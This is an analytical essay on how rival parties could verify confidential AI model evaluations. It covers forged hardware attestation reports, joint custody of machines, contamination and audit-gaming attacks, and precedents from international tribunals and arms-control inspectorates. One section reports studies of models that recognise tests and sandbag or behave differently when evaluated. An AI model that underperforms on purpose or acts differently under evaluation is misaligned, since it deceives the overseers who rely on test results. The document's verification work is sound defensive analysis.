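In September 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed WireTap, an attack on SGX, an older Intel technology. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, they recovered the attestation key by attaching a device to the server's memory, using second-hand electronics that cost less than $1,000. In October, Chuang, Seto and colleagues described in *TEE.fail* how they extended the attack to newer servers and to TDX, again for under $1,000. They could sign any report with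 the keys they recovered, and they passed Nvidia's checks while running GPU workloads, including software for a language model, with no protection.

An expert could not spot the forgeries. According to the review, one forged TDX report verified at Intel's highest trust level even though it contained nonsensical measurements. Separately, KU Leuven announced that its researchers and colleagues in Birmingham had extracted secrets from protected servers with a module costing less than 50 euros.

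Intel and AMD had already excluded such attacks from what their products promise to resist. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) reaffirmed that position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said that AMD planned no mitigations. AMD later patched a different flaw that required physical access, but still called it out of scope (AMD, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*). The weakness behind the TEE.fail attack is in the memory-encryption hardware, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix it with a software update. Sakurai still thought it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix (*TEE Anchor*, September 2026).

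Some attacks don't need physical access. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a software-only attack that let a dishonest operator forge AMD reports with a 100% success rate (Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). AMD has released patches, and a judge can insist on patched firmware in future runs, but that doesn't help with reports signed earlier. The researchers had told AMD about the flaw in August 2025, eight months before the public knew of it, so a report from an affected machine may have looked like good evidence in January 2026 and become doubtful in April.

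### What forgery does to a case

A developer that owns the evaluation machine and recovers the machine's attestation key could run a weaker model and sign a report stating that W scored 388. The false report would pass every check, and the developer could use it as evidence of good conduct. The same access would probably let the developer read the test items, so the evaluator could lose both the case and its secrets.

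An evaluator with a stolen key could instead frame the developer. If the agreed program issues a report whenever the loaded weights don't match the commitment, the evaluator can forge such a report. It doesn't need access to the evaluation machine if the judge accepts reports from any genuine Intel processor, because it can buy its own server and use that server's key. The evidence would then fail the defamation-freeness test.

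The second consequence helps a guilty party even if nobody has forged anything. If the developer loaded the wrong weights and a genuine report records this, the developer can still claim that the evaluator made the report with a stolen key. Before 2025, a judge might have dismissed this as far-fetched. Now the developer can point to published demonstrations of such attacks for under $1,000, and the judge can't tell a genuine report from a forged one by examining it. A guilty owner could also publish its own machine's key after the run, so that anyone might have written the report. Entering every report in a public log immediately would show that it existed before the key became public, but not that the evaluator lacked the key at the time.

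An attestation report can still be useful evidence if the judge considers who could have forged it. A report that favours the machine's owner is weak evidence because the owner could have forged it, so a report that incriminates the owner is stronger. This holds only if the judge knows which machine produced the report and the other side never had access to that machine.

### Registered machines in joint custody

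The simplest remedy is to accept reports only from machines on an agreed list. In Sakurai's scheme, the organisation that runs a machine signs a certificate containing the processor's unique identifier, and the judge compares it with the identifier in the report. A stolen key is tied to the machine it came from, so a key from a server that isn't on the list is useless. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on TDX. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard, describes a similar scheme that Intel is developing for its own processors.

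Both schemes help when the organisation that signs is trustworthy. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach that organisation's own machines, but a dishonest developer could do this if it ran the evaluation in its own building. Rezabek and colleagues assume the data centre is a disinterested third party that would lose more in reputation than it could gain by tampering. This assumption is reasonable for a bank's customers but much weaker for a treaty, because the data centre has to obey the government of the country it is in.

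Rivals therefore need to register the machines jointly and keep them in joint custody. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organisations that keeps a shared registry of machines, already sends human witnesses to verify where they are. The review objects that this doesn't scale, but an evaluation needs only a few machines. The parties could proceed like this:

1. They buy several servers on the open market and choose at random which to use, so that neither side can easily tamper with them in advance.
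2. With both sides present, they reset the machine's identity. The review explains that on Intel machines this gives the processor a new identifier, so reports signed under the old one no longer match the registration.
3. Both sign a certificate for the new identifier.
4. They lock the machine in a tamper-evident enclosure and guard it together.

The reset matters because a seal doesn't help if somebody copied the key before the parties closed the enclosure. Continuous guarding matters because the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes, according to the review. Monthly seal checks would reveal an intrusion only if the intruder couldn't replace the seals convincingly. An ordinary server also doesn't erase its keys when someone opens it, unlike the sealed sensor packages that Sandia designed for test-ban monitoring.

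A broken seal would make every report since the last inspection suspect, without showing who broke it. A developer who disliked its score could therefore break the seal to discredit the result. The parties can reduce this temptation by having the machine first issue a report with only a commitment to the score, then reveal the score after they have inspected the enclosure. The developer may have a good idea of how its model did, but it would have to break the seal before knowing the score.

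### Two suppliers and two more signatures

The parties could also run the evaluation twice, on processors from different manufacturers, and accept the score only if the two reports agree. This would protect against a flaw like Fabricked, which affected AMD alone, or against a manufacturer that forged reports for its government. It would offer less protection against someone who can open both machines, because TEE.fail affected both Intel and AMD.

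Schnabl and colleagues point out that using several kinds of secure hardware makes the result more reliable but the secrets less safe. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of controlling each of two machines, independently. The chance that it controls both, and can make them agree on a false score, is 0.25%. But the chance that it controls at least one, and can read the weights and the test items, is almost 10%, up from 5% with one machine. For a rival's model weights, that looks like a bad trade unless joint custody makes both chances very small.

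Adding a signature from each party carries much less risk to the secrets. When the run ends, each party signs the machine's report and the state of the enclosure, still without knowing the score. This follows Simmons's principle that no party should be able to produce the evidence alone. An evaluator with a stolen key can't frame the developer by inventing a report later, because the report would lack the developer's signature. The developer also can't sign a report and later claim that the evaluator invented it.

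These signatures confirm which report the machine issued, but not whether it is true. If the developer had secretly taken control of the machine before the run, the evaluator would sign its false report in good faith. A party could also refuse to sign, so the agreement should treat refusing without stating a defect as a breach, with a penalty like the one for failing to answer a challenge.

If someone still disputes a signed report, the parties can reload the committed weights and test items and demand zero-knowledge proofs of the contested answers. Someone with a stolen attestation key can't use it to forge these proofs.

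## Violations that leave statistical evidence or none

Every certificate described so far proves that somebody broke a rule about messages or computations. A party can also spoil an evaluation without breaking any such rule. What an accuser can prove depends on the kind of violation:

| Kind of violation | Examples | Who can prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Provable from signed records | Two signed scores for one run, a 501st query, different answers to a repeated item | The honest party alone |
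| Provable only with an answer from the accused | Swapped weights, a false score announced by the evaluator | The accused holds the secret, so the judge demands a proof and penalises silence |
| Not provable as a breach of the protocol | Deliberate underperformance, training on leaked items, copying secrets through a side channel, changing a public model that the developer never promised to keep | Nobody, though statistics may give grounds for suspicion |

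If the judge trusts the machine, an attestation report can prove that the weights were swapped, even without the developer's help. No cryptographic tool does the same for the violations in the bottom row.

### A model that does worse on tests

Suppose W gives wrong answers about cyberattacks whenever a prompt looks like a test, a behaviour researchers call *sandbagging*. The developer may have trained W to do this, or it may have developed unintentionally. The developer can still truthfully prove that W produced every wrong answer.

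A model can sandbag this way only if it can tell tests from ordinary use. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news account of the report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Both sides of a treaty would face the problem. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) described Chinese models going from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within months.

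A model can think about a test without deliberately failing it. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of an earlier AISI report, said that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but that there was no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously.

A model's silence about being tested doesn't prove much either. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites AISI's results for two earlier Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests in 45.5% of cases when researchers asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned them unprompted in only 2.3%, down from 11.0%.

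The effect of evaluation on behaviour varies. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which its author calls very tentative, in which one added sentence told the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that sentence, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the previous version's behaviour hardly changed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found the opposite pattern at OpenAI, where all six models studied behaved less safely in evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. A gap between behaviour in tests and in real use is therefore not, on its own, a sign of deceit.

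The evaluator can at least measure the gap by presenting 250 randomly chosen items as an exam and disguising the other 250 as ordinary user requests. Suppose the model gets 178 of the exam items right and 210 of the disguised ones. The total is still 388, but chance alone would produce a difference that large in fewer than one run in 1,000. At the disguised rate, the model would have scored 420 on the full set, above the threshold of 400. The result shows that presentation affects the score, but not whether the developer planned that effect. The test could also miss sandbagging by a model that recognizes the disguised items as part of an evaluation.

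An agreement can make part of this problem easier to judge by requiring specific steps to bring out the model's full ability. A judge can then check whether the developer took those steps, even though nobody can prove what the model was capable of. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the EU's Code of Practice already requires evaluation methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging. Sometimes it is best to give no verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model because it so often said that it was being tested.

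### Training on leaked test items

A developer that obtains the 500 items can train W on them before committing to it, and the run itself will be flawless.

Oren and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, devised a way to detect this without seeing the training data. Language models tend to memorise the order of the examples they train on. If the order of a test's items is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the test has no reason to prefer one order to another. In our example, the evaluator would put the items in a random order when it commits to them. A program in the shared environment would then do the following:

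1. Calculate how probable the model finds the full text of the items in the committed order.
2. Repeat the calculation for 999 random orders.
3. Count how many of those orders, *k*, the model finds at least as probable as the committed one, and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{1000}$$

An uncontaminated model has a one in 1,000 chance of ranking the committed order first. The agreement would have to allow these extra calculations because they go beyond asking each item once.

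Oren and colleagues' test worked on a model with only 1.4 billion parameters, on test sets of 1,000 examples, and on datasets that appeared only a few times in the training data. The team found little evidence of widespread contamination in four public models. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) later used the test on multilingual benchmarks with models of about 7 billion parameters, and flagged all but one model at a significance level of 0.001. The two results cover different models and datasets, so they needn't conflict. A public benchmark may also be in an order that reads naturally, such as by topic, and a model could assign that order a higher probability without having seen it before, which choosing the order at random rules out.

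A developer that knows about the test can shuffle the stolen items before training, so a negative result is weak evidence that it didn't train on them. The judge can conclude from a positive result that the items reached the training data, but would need other evidence to decide how they got there and who was responsible. An evaluator could post its own items on an obscure web page, wait for the developer's software to collect them, and then accuse the developer of theft.

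### Passing a proven audit with a bad model

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a developer that knows the items can do more than memorise them. They attacked systems in which a company commits to a secret model and proves in zero knowledge that it passes an audit. The cryptography works as intended, but the systems are vulnerable because the proof covers only the audit data.

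Their example is an insurer that wants to deny claims but has to pass an accuracy audit. The insurer obtains the audit cases and builds its training data around them:

1. It includes every audit case with the correct answer.
2. Around each audit case, it adds many nearly identical cases marked "deny".
3. It trains a *decision tree*, a model that reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, in the ordinary way.

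The tree answers correctly on the audit cases and denies almost everything else. The insurer can still prove that it trained the tree correctly, because the cheating is confined to the training data. In experiments on standard datasets, such models could score over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data from the same source. Common statistical checks for a difference between the training data and the audit data didn't detect the attack.

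Luck and colleagues examined nine published systems. Three were vulnerable, and three more would be if the auditor used public data, as their designers had suggested. The main experiments used decision trees. Tests on neural networks were only preliminary, so the figures don't show how well the attack would work on a large language model.

The remedy is for the developer to commit to its model first. The auditor then draws fresh test items at random before the developer proves its result. This also prevents contamination, since nobody can train a committed model on items that don't exist yet. In the 500-item run, the evaluator should choose its items after the developer publishes its commitment to W.

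Fresh items still leave ordinary sampling error. With *n* items, the chance that the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by δ or more is at most

$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}$$

Luck and colleagues calculate that 10,000 items keep this chance below one in 1,000 for an error of 2 percentage points. With 500 items, the same confidence allows an error of almost 9 points. A model that scores 388, or 77.6%, could therefore have a true accuracy above the 80% threshold, so an honest rerun with new items could easily give 405. The guarantee also covers only questions of the same kind as the test. If W behaves differently on anything that looks like a test, fresh test questions won't reveal it.

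### Copying secrets without sending a message

The time a calculation takes, the power it uses and its memory traffic can all depend on the data, so measuring them can reveal it. A party can measure these *side channels* without sending or signing anything. A developer that attached a memory probe to the evaluation machine, as in the attacks on secure processors, could read the test items without leaving any sign of it in the transcript.

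The evaluator might detect the theft later if it has planted trap questions. Suppose it includes 20 unscored questions about invented facts and picks the "correct" answer to each at random from four options. A model that guessed would match all 20 about once in a trillion attempts, so if the developer's next model does, that is strong evidence that the answers leaked. But the evaluator also knew the answers and could have leaked them itself. A thief who suspects traps can also leave out any question whose answer looks invented.

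### Testing whether a public service runs the promised model

When the evaluator can't demand a proof that the developer's public service runs W, it can compare the service's replies with those W would produce. Researchers developed such tests to catch companies that charge for one model and run a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) lists the possible substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a modified version or an unrelated model. A test's *false-positive rate* is how often it flags an honest provider, and its *false-negative rate* is how often it misses a substitution.

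*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduced a test that takes one reply from the service for each question and ranks it among replies that the auditor generates with the genuine model. If the service runs the genuine model, every rank is equally likely. The questions look ordinary because a provider that recognised test questions could send only those to the genuine model. An older method, model equality testing, collects several replies from both the service and the genuine model and measures the statistical distance between the two sets.

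Honest providers complicate both methods, because they run the same model with different settings and hidden instructions. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test to allow for this:

1. The auditor scores how surprising each reply is to the genuine model, compared with what that model would typically write.
2. It finds the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the replies are, at which the scores for the whole batch average out to about zero. This absorbs most harmless differences in settings.
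3. It counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. If there are more than honest settings would explain, it flags the service. For short replies from one of the models, the limit was 7 out of 200.

Mei and colleagues tried the methods on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, with 200 requests per audit. In the substitution tests, another model wrote 10% of the replies. The table gives the results for short replies and each model's main substitute.

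| Method | Highest false-positive rate, Qwen / Gemma | False-negative rate, Qwen / Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-based uniformity test | 0.3% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Model equality testing | 0.5% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| API-TAIL | 3.5% / 0.3% | 67% / 11% |

The older methods look worse here partly because Mei and colleagues adapted them to allow for many honest settings. API-TAIL did well overall, catching 10% substitution 99% of the time in the median of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. But its detection rate never rose above 7% for long replies from the previous release of Qwen, run on the developer's own platform, even when that release produced a quarter of the replies. A developer who substitutes a model closely related to W might therefore well go undetected.

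All three methods need the genuine model, which the evaluator doesn't have. The parties could send the service's replies to the shared environment and score them there against the committed W.

### Why most accusations could be false

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low. Whether it is low enough depends on how common cheating is. Suppose developers cheat in one run out of 1,000, and a test catches 90% of cheaters. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged developer cheated is

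$$P(\text{cheated} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 8\%$$

In 100,000 runs, the test would flag 90 of the 100 cheaters and 999 honest developers, so about eleven out of twelve accusations would be false.

Repeating the test helps a great deal if the errors are independent and the judge acts only when every test gives a flag:

| Number of tests | Cheaters flagged every time, out of 100 | Honest developers flagged every time, out of 99,900 | Chance that a flagged developer cheated |
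|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 2 | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| 3 | 73 | 0.1 | 99.9% |

False alarms in repeated tests are often not independent. One provider in the *API-TAIL* study openly added its own instructions to every conversation, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. Asking that provider another 200 questions would mostly repeat the mistake. If half of the 999 false alarms in the example had lasting causes like this, two flags would mean only a 14% chance of cheating, and a third would add nothing. A second test is more useful if it works differently.

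An accuser can also mislead the judge by running many tests and reporting only the flags. If an evaluator runs 100 independent tests on an honest developer, each with a 1% false-positive rate, there is a 63% chance of at least one flag. The parties should agree in advance on which tests to run and how often, and the evaluator should have to disclose every result.

### What a judge may infer

The 8% figure assumes that one run in 1,000 is dishonest. If one in ten were, the same flag would mean a 91% chance of cheating. Rivals will disagree about this rate, and a judge has little basis for choosing one. The judge can instead report how much more likely the result is if the developer cheated than if it didn't. Here that ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.01, or 90, and each government can combine it with its own view of the developer. The ratio is only as reliable as the error rates behind it, which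 ought to come from tests on models and settings like those in dispute.

Whether a ratio of 90 or 8,100 is enough for a finding of guilt depends on the tribunal's standard of proof. Without deciding guilt, the judge can respond to a flag by demanding a zero-knowledge proof, if the accused agreed to answer such challenges. Producing the proof takes an honest developer some computing time but does not harm its reputation. The judge can also declare a score unreliable and order a new run with fresh items, some of them disguised as ordinary requests. If the model then scores 420, the original agreement keeps it off the market, whether or not anyone meant to deceive the evaluator.

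## How existing tribunals and treaty inspectorates handle secret evidence

International courts and inspectorates have dealt with withheld evidence since the 1940s. They have handled it best when the parties agreed on a procedure before the dispute, neutral experts did the technical work, and someone could account for the evidence from the moment it was collected. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, has twice ruled on a serious charge while one side kept relevant documents secret.

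### Withheld documents at the ICJ

In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters near Corfu, and 44 people died. The UK's main theory was that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's help. A former Yugoslav naval officer testified that he had seen mines loaded onto two ships a few days earlier. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the ICJ held that such a grave charge against a state required more certainty than his testimony provided.

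The UK also argued that Albania must at least have known about the mines. Because Albania controlled its own waters, the UK could hardly get direct proof, so the ICJ let the UK rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. The inferences still had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt", and Albania's control of its waters didn't by itself shift the burden of proof.

Much of the circumstantial evidence came from neutral experts. The ICJ appointed naval officers from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands. When their first report seemed inconclusive, the court sent two of them to the site to run experiments in front of Albanian officials and both parties' experts. On a moonless night, observers at an Albanian look-out post could see and hear a blacked-out motor ship about 1,800 metres away. The minelayers would have passed within about 500 metres of the coast and stayed for at least two hours.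 The ICJ concluded that Albania must have known about the minelaying, and by 11 votes to 5 held it responsible for the explosions.

In the Corfu Channel case, Albania alleged that the British warships had been on a political mission, and the ICJ asked for the naval orders, known as XCU. The UK refused, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses wouldn't answer questions about the orders. The ICJ drew no adverse conclusion from the refusal and ruled, by 14 votes to 2, that the ships' passage had been lawful. But it had treated Albania's failure to protest about the minefield as a sign that Albania knew of it.

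The evaluator in a confidential evaluation is in much the same position as the UK was in *Corfu Channel*, because the developer controls the model. A judge who followed that ruling would let the evaluator use circumstantial evidence, but a weak case would still fail. For example, a gap between a model's scores on exam items and on disguised ones would leave room for reasonable doubt about whether the developer planned it.

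In the second case, Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide during the 1992–1995 Bosnian war. Serbia had blacked out parts of its Supreme Defence Council's records as military secrets. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had the full versions, but the public copies were censored at Serbia's request (JURIST's *ICJ did not review full ICTY archive in holding Serbia not guilty*, 2007). Bosnia asked the ICJ to order Serbia to produce the missing passages, and argued that Serbia's refusal should shift the burden of proof.

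The ICJ (2007) did not order Serbia to produce the documents. It said that Bosnia already had extensive evidence, and that it had noted Bosnia's suggestion that the court could draw its own conclusions. It didn't say what conclusions it drew, if any. The ICJ's Statute requires it to take "formal note" of a refusal to produce documents, but without an order, there was no formal refusal to note.

The two judgments set different standards of proof for different charges:

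| Charge | What the ICJ required | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Albania colluded in laying the mines | A degree of certainty suited to a charge of exceptional gravity | Not proved |
| Albania knew about the mines | Inferences that leave no room for reasonable doubt | Proved |
| Serbia committed genocide | Evidence that is "fully conclusive", including on whether the acts were Serbia's | Not proved |
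| Serbia failed to prevent genocide | A high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the charge | Proved for Srebrenica |

The decision not to demand the records was controversial. IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* quotes a dissent in which the court's vice-president called its handling of them regrettable. Lawyers quoted in memoria.cat's *Srebrenica, la vergonya d'Europa* said that Belgrade had openly told the war crimes tribunal it wanted the passages removed to protect its case at the ICJ. Nine months after the judgment, a book published in Montenegro included extracts from the transcripts, and IWPR's *New Light Shed on Belgrade Role in Bosnian War* (2007) reported hints in them that the ruling might have been wrong. The extracts don't settle the matter, but a court can't know how much disputed passages would have changed its ruling if it never sees them.

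A treaty can avoid this problem by stating the consequences of silence in advance. The UK government's *Annex 31a*, which sets the rules of procedure for disputes under the UK–New Zealand trade agreement, lets a panel request documents that a party controls and "draw adverse inferences" if the party doesn't provide them. The AI challenge procedure described earlier goes further by setting a deadline and a penalty, so the judge doesn't have to decide what the silence means.

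The Bosnia judgment also sets out which evidence the ICJ trusts. The court is cautious about material that was prepared for a case or comes from a single source. It prefers records made at the time by people with direct knowledge, and pays particular attention to statements that go against the interests of the party making them. By these criteria, a signed transcript is much stronger evidence than a log that the developer prints out after the dispute begins, because the parties create the transcript during the run and the cheater's own signature counts against the cheater.

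Even a signed contradiction might not be "fully conclusive" if the accused state says that someone stole its key. The ICJ applied its strictest standard both to whether the alleged acts happened and to whether they were the state's. The parties could deal with this by agreeing in advance that each is responsible for anything signed with its registered key until it reports the key stolen.

### Confidential business information at the WTO

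The World Trade Organization (WTO) has more detailed rules for secret evidence. For years, the United States and the European Union accused each other of illegally subsidising Boeing and Airbus, and the evidence included commercial information that neither manufacturer wanted the other to see. The procedures for one Airbus panel, printed in the WTO's *European Communities and Certain Member States*, set two levels of secrecy. Business confidential information (BCI) was non-public information whose disclosure could harm the company it came from. Highly sensitive business information (HSBI) had stricter protection.

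| | BCI | HSBI |
|---|---|---|
| Who could hear it at the hearing | The panel, and approved people from the two parties and the WTO's staff | The panel, and only those people with HSBI approval |
| In the written text of a speech | In single brackets | In double brackets and deleted |
| Full written version | The same text | One paper copy each for the panel and the other party, on coloured paper |
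| When someone was about to say it aloud | The video crew left the room | The video crew and everyone without HSBI approval left |

The rules also covered where people could read the most sensitive files. For the Airbus appeal, the WTO kept these files in a safe at its offices, where the appeal judges and their staff read them on computers with no network connection. The WTO's *United States* shows that a later panel on tax incentives for Boeing adopted its own procedures for both kinds of information.

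The WTO showed the public an edited video of the Airbus panel's April 2013 hearing two days after it took place. Either party could have confidential passages cut first. At the 2017 appeal hearing, the public could watch only the opening statements, again with a delay (Bahamas Trade Info's *Public broadcast of statements in Airbus compliance appeal proceedings*, 2017). In published submissions and rulings, brackets mark deleted figures or passages, so a reader can follow the argument but can't check a conclusion that depends on the missing figures.

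The procedures themselves led to disputes. The EU accused the United States of breaking the confidentiality rules and of giving unauthorised people access to its information, and the panel ruled on both complaints in June 2013. The parties had also disagreed about whether the United States had to return or destroy confidential material from the original case.

These rules keep secrets from the public and from a rival manufacturer, but not from the opposing government's approved lawyers and advisers. That is reasonable for aircraft prices, because the government lawyers who read them don't sell aircraft. It wouldn't work for the 500 test items if the developer were a government, because its representatives could read the items and describe them to the engineers. WTO-style rules would suit less sensitive papers in an AI dispute, such as contracts, maintenance records and correspondence about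 the run.

### Split samples and sealed custody

Chemical weapons inspectors have to produce evidence that the accused state can't dismiss as contaminated or planted. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) works under a treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, that sets out the procedure:

1. Inspectors take the sample while representatives of the inspected state watch. The state may keep part of it or take a duplicate.
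2. The inspectors seal the sample and record everyone who handles it, so that they can account for it from collection to analysis.
3. If analysis has to take place off-site, at least two designated laboratories do it. These are laboratories that have passed the OPCW's regular proficiency tests.
4. The OPCW's own laboratory divides the sample and sends each designated laboratory a portion along with control samples, some of them clean and some deliberately spiked. The laboratories don't know which are which.

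The duplicate sample protects an honest state from a false accusation, because the state can run its own analysis. The control samples show whether a laboratory finds chemicals that aren't there or misses ones that are.

In 2018, the UK asked the OPCW to investigate the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury. Designated laboratories confirmed the UK's identification of the nerve agent. The OPCW named the chemical in a confidential report to member states but not in its public summary. Russia's foreign minister then said that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different agent, BZ. The OPCW replied that its own staff had put a BZ precursor into a control sample. Quoting one laboratory result without its context can make a sound procedure look corrupt, and quoting one message from a signed transcript can mislead in the same way.

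The Convention also protects commercial secrets. During a challenge inspection, the inspected state can negotiate to have samples tested only for chemicals on the treaty's lists and their breakdown products. A company can then show that it isn't making nerve agents without revealing what else is in its products. This resembles a zero-knowledge proof, except that everyone has to trust the instrument and its software.

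An AI evaluation could follow most of this procedure. Each party could keep a sealed, encrypted copy of the committed files, and two independent teams could repeat a disputed run on separate machines. The extra machines would increase the risk to the secrets, as using two kinds of secure hardware would. The evaluator could also include a control model whose score it already knows, which would reveal a grading error without exposing W.

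### Intelligence documents and the nuclear agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) separates the technical report from the finding of non-compliance. Under its Statute, inspectors report suspected non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board votes on whether the state has broken its obligations and reports any non-compliance to the UN Security Council. In September 2005, the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, and it referred the matter to the Security Council the following February. Governments with political interests therefore make the final decision, however careful the inspectors were.

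Inspectors also receive documents from national intelligence services, which may be unwilling to reveal their sources. In 2003, the IAEA examined letters that supposedly showed Iraq buying uranium from Niger. It compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence. It concluded that the letters were forgeries, and outside experts agreed.

A longer dispute concerned documents that appeared to describe Iranian work on a nuclear warhead. Iran called them fabrications. The IAEA had received much of the material only in electronic form and didn't have permission to give Iran copies, so Iran couldn't fully examine the evidence against it. In 2008, the IAEA said the material seemed to come from several sources and was detailed and generally consistent. By 2011, it had information from more than ten member states and its own work, and judged the whole body of evidence credible.

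Agreement between independent sources is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that a particular file is genuine. Electronic copies are easy to alter, and an accuser who protects its source also hides the details that might expose a forgery. The test-ban network avoids this problem by signing its readings at the station, as the parties to an AI evaluation would sign their messages during the run.

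### Zero-knowledge proofs for nuclear warheads

Nuclear disarmament poses a problem very similar to that of confidential evaluations. A state that promises to dismantle a warhead has to show inspectors that the object is real without revealing its design. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge method in *Nature*. The inspector compares the object with a *template*, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

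A beam of neutrons passes through the object to an array of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts would normally form an image of the interior. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads each detector with enough counts to bring its expected total to the same target. If the target is 5,000 and the host expects 1,000 neutrons at one detector and 4,000 at another, it preloads about 4,000 counts in the first and 1,000 in the second. After the test, both should read about 5,000.

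Random variation could still give something away, since neutron counts scatter more when their average is higher. The host therefore makes the preloads vary in the same way, following what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. If *N* is the expected count from the object, the two parts add up to

$$\text{Poisson}(5000 - N) + \text{Poisson}(N) = \text{Poisson}(5000)$$

The total has the same average and scatter whatever *N* is, so it reveals nothing about the design. The scatter is about 71 counts. If a fake lets through 1,400 neutrons where a real warhead lets through 1,000, the detector reads about 5,400. That is about 400 too many, more than five times the scatter, so it is easy to notice.

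The host could preload the detectors to match a fake. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the template and which on the object. A set that makes a fake look right would make the template look wrong, so the host has a one-half chance of being caught each time it submits a fake. The chance of ten fakes all escaping detection is about one in a thousand. Spot checks in covert protocols use the same idea.

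The 2014 paper tested the method in computer simulations. In 2016, Philippe, Glaser and colleagues demonstrated it with real neutrons on arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes. Their detectors recorded neutrons as bubbles and had no electronics that either side could tamper with. In 2018, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian at MIT tested another approach, based on how particular isotopes absorb gamma rays. They could distinguish objects containing depleted uranium from hoaxes that contained lead instead. To disguise the measurement, this approach uses a foil whose composition the inspector doesn't know.

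These experiments show that the physics works on stand-ins, but they don't show that two governments would accept the method for real warheads. Two of the method's difficulties also apply to AI. First, it protects an honest host only if the object closely matches the template, because differences appear in the readings and reveal part of the design. Second, the inspector has to know that the template is genuine. Glaser and colleagues suggested taking it from a deployed missile that the inspector picks at random, since a state is unlikely to keep fakes on its missiles. The template then has to stay in custody. An AI developer could similarly commit to a specially weakened W, so the inspector would need to check it against the model that serves the public, which is the nearest equivalent of the deployed missile.

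### The case for zero-knowledge proofs in court

*Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) argues that courts too often face a choice between full disclosure and none. Confidentiality agreements don't solve this, because they provide compensation only after a leak, and the victim may struggle to prove its losses. The paper proposes zero-knowledge proofs as a middle course.

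Their simplest example is a company that accuses a competitor of stealing its customer list. If the competitor could have got the names only by theft, the question is how many records the two lists share. One side could reveal its list and the other could prove the number of matches from a committed list. Or both could keep their lists secret and produce the proof through secure two-party computation. The court and the parties would choose between the two methods, and the court would still decide whether the matches showed theft.

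Bamberger and colleagues also consider companies that plant fake entries in their databases to identify thieves. Showing a fake entry in court makes it useless for catching the next thief. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a competitor's database contains a fake entry without revealing which one. The same method could protect the trap questions that an evaluator plants among its test items.

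For computer programs, an expert could define a similarity test without seeing either program, and the parties would then run it in zero knowledge. The expert would learn no secrets, so neither side would have to worry about the expert later working for the other.

One objection is that judges can't check the mathematics. In a procedure that Bamberger and colleagues sketch for secret forensic software, the court and the defendant run a program that verifies the proof. The judge would therefore have to trust that program, and the forgery of Google's proof showed that such trust can be misplaced. The ICJ faced a similar problem in *Corfu Channel*. Its judges couldn't assess how visible a minelayer was at night, so they appointed experts from neutral countries. Neutral experts could likewise check the proof software, preferably before a dispute arises.

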